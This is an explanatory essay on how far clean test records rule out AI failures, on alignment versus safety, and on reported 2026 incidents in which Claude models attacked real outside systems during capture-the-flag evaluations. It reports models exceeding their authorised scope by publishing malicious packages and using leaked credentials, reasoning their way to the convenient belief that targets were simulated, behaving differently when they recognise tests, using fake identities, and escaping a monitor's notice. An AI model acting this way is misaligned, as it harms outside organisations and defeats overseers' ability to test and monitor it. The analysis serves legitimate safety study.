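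Listing only the failures doesn't work, for the same reason that tailored utility functions don't. Specifying which ten of ten million occasions were failures takes about 211 bits, plus a few more to say that there were ten, so the list cancels the whole gain.

Even if the failures have something in common, the cause may be an inability. For example, a system that fails whenever someone writes in Basque may just not know Basque.

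### What a clean record rules out

Often a system has never failed in testing at all. If it fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−np)

If a system fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials drops to 5 per cent when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. For 10,000 trials the limit is 0.0003, or 300 failures in a million uses. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. A fault that occurs once in a million uses has only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a test of 10,000.

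The trials also have to be independent, which is easy to overlook with language models. If the system fails on particular kinds of prompt, as Gemini did on particular multiplications, repeating the same prompts adds almost no evidence. Running a hundred prompts a hundred times each gives 10,000 trials but in effect tests only a hundred situations, so the limit on the share of situations in which the system fails is 3 per cent.

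The calculation also assumes that the tests look like real use to the system. Suppose a system misbehaves in 1 per cent of the cases it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 999 of every thousand tests. In 10,000 tests it would fail 0.1 times on average, so it has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record. With a clean record, the formula gives a limit of 300 failures in a million real uses, when the true number is 10,000. More tests of the same kind would help a little, but tests that the system can't recognise would help far more.

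Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to do well on alignment benchmarks. There is no settled method for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. A model can also behave *worse* when it thinks it is being tested, if it concludes that nothing it does is real.

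### Aligned, competent and safe

A system can be aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its principal wants, without being competent or safe. An assistant that orders drugs for a hospital and confuses milligrams with micrograms may be aligned, but it isn't competent, and patients could die. An assistant that orders competently but quietly favours a supplier is misaligned. Either assistant may be safe to use if the hospital's pharmacist checks every order and rejects the bad ones.

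Hubinger calls a system impact aligned if it does nothing that people would judge to be bad or dangerous, which is close to what most people mean by safe. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* explains that a system is impact aligned if it has both intent alignment, in Hubinger's sense, and capability robustness, which roughly means staying good at pursuing the behavioural objective in new circumstances. The post also considers defining intent alignment by the goal that the system represents internally. Capability robustness would then no longer be the right property to combine with it, because a system can pursue one goal internally and appear from the outside to pursue another.

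A system that does no harm isn't necessarily aligned, since it may be too weak or too closely supervised to do any. A harmful act doesn't prove misalignment either, because we also need to know why the system did it. Anthropic had to answer this question about its own models in 2026.

### Claude models on the real internet

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. In September, the longer *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident. All four took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a piece of secret information, the flag. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had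 given them access. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. It read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a certain software package, and that nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. To publish malicious code under that name, Mythos 5 spent hundreds of steps trying to register an email address, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. All fifteen probably belonged to security firms that scan new packages, and one leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter the firm's live database.

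In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to a false belief. The models kept writing that they were in a simulation, and they attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. A critic whose list appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the company also wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of the configuration error "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and that it later backed away from this claim.

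If a false belief caused the harmful behaviour, correcting the information should change it. Anthropic tested this by restarting the models from just before a harmful step in the record and adding extra evidence.

| Model | What the researchers added | Share of re-runs that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the target was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | 0% |
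| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was a real business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 had come across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the organisers had arranged for it to take part. Evidence that the company was real therefore did not change its behaviour, but evidence that the attack was unauthorised did. Most of the re-runs that continued after the banner appeared only read pages or data. This is roughly what a false belief that it had permission would produce.

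But Opus 4.7 could easily have corrected that belief. When researchers asked who exactly had authorised it to test a real company's system, it conceded every time that nobody had. Yet it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5 per cent of re-runs.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of re-runs, and signs that the target was real raised this to 88 per cent. It still went ahead just as often. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of re-runs.

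### Recklessness and convenient beliefs

A model that stops when it is certain of causing harm, but not when harm is only likely, gives harm some weight, but too little. At one point researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5 per cent. An agent that maximises expected utility, and is sure of getting the flag if it goes ahead, would go ahead at those odds only if it counted the harm as less than twenty times as bad as missing the flag. It is hard to believe that Anthropic would give so little weight to putting malware on a public repository.

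If we define goals by behaviour, this trade-off is part of the model's goals. A utility function ranks combinations of outcomes as well as single ones, and the function that best fits Mythos 5 ranks getting the flag with a fair chance of harming strangers above getting no flag and harming no one. Anthropic calls this recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks.

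The 5 per cent figure is suspiciously low. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1 per cent of its steps. It could recognise the real internet, so inability doesn't explain the error.

The agent's answers also changed after it decided to publish the package. Researchers stopped the record at many points and asked it whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the decision, it admitted the possibility in up to 88 per cent of answers. By the time it published the package, some 1,300 steps later, the share was close to zero. When it did admit some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, in 56 per cent of cases it then said there was no risk, and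 in only 7 per cent it stopped or did less.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. Honest mistakes about whether a system is real should sometimes lead a model to stop when it could safely have continued, but the errors here nearly all favoured finishing the task. In bias-variance terms, they were mostly bias, in the direction that a goal of capturing the flag would predict. The model's wish to continue seems to have helped produce its belief that it was in a simulation, so treating that belief as an independent excuse for the behaviour gets the explanation partly backwards.

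Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt in the model's activations, using a tool that describes them in ordinary language. In 19 per cent of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 explicitly mentioned a simulation, the tool's descriptions included signs that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions.

Some of the results fit neither a bad trade-off nor a convenient belief. When researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90 per cent of re-runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if three of its own turns followed the reminder. Its goals presumably hadn't changed in three turns. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, where the model continues a course of action largely because it has already started, which looks more like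 a habit than a preference.

An internal research model's mistake was more plausibly an honest one. After its target shut down, the model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Much later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. This was partly luck, since the model stopped within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of re-runs from that point. But when researchers gave it a permitted way to abandon a broken task, it always did so soon after the target shut down. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times before and during its attacks, but the command didn't work. Both models seem to have continued more because they had no way to stop than because they were determined to capture the flag whatever the consequences.

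### Why Anthropic called it misaligned

Mythos 5 was arguably aligned but mistaken. Its principal had asked it to attack computers, told it that the setting was artificial, and set no limits on where it could look. It stayed on the task, and it stopped when someone told it plainly that the target was real, which counts as responding to correction under the apples and oranges test.

The case fails because the correction had to be so blunt. Anthropic wanted the flag only if the model could get it without harming outsiders. At one step the model wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack on real systems and not acceptable, but it then persuaded itself that the repository was simulated. An assistant trying to do what its principal wants would have checked, because so much depended on the answer. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. So Christiano's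 definition can class the model as misaligned here even if it had no hidden goal. It was trying to get the flag, as Anthropic wanted, but not trying nearly hard enough to avoid harming outsiders.

Evidence from training supports this verdict. Anthropic had trained another version of Mythos 5 that included some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. It released the version trained without these tasks, which employees found more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Biased reasoning that training can reduce in this way is a standing tendency, and a single bad run would have been poor evidence of it.

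The assessment doesn't cover everything Mythos 5 did. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents, but in a separate July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that this involved severe dishonesty as well as overreach. Recklessness alone explains that incident less well, because deceiving someone takes more than giving too little weight to a possible harm.

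### How far the evidence reaches

The rate of such failures depends on which runs one counts. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the four incidents, or one in 120 million. Its first scan found three in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, but covered only cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic then built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs. All these figures are compatible with a single policy that is mostly harmless but dangerous in one kind of situation. Anthropic doesn't know how often that situation comes up in ordinary use.

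Newer models did better in the simulated exercise, with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. They acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the exercise can't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being tested. Counting harmful runs can't settle that disagreement, because both explanations predict fewer of them.

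Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues more broadly that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. It argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but for misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low. This distinction is sensible because a clean record is much better evidence against a fault that shows up everywhere than against one that shows up once in a million uses. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

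METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. They base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the success of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They therefore judge the models fairly safe without concluding that they are aligned, and call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

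They also doubt that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Evidence is weak if it would have looked much the same whether the risk was low or high. For example, if an assessment would produce a low risk estimate nine times in ten when the risk is low, and seven times in ten when it is high, a low estimate raises the odds that the risk is low by a factor of only about 1.3. The review is also limited, because METR based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

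The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Anthropic's tests on the Mythos 5 incident had already exposed one weakness. A monitor designed to catch sabotage and unusual recklessness flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.
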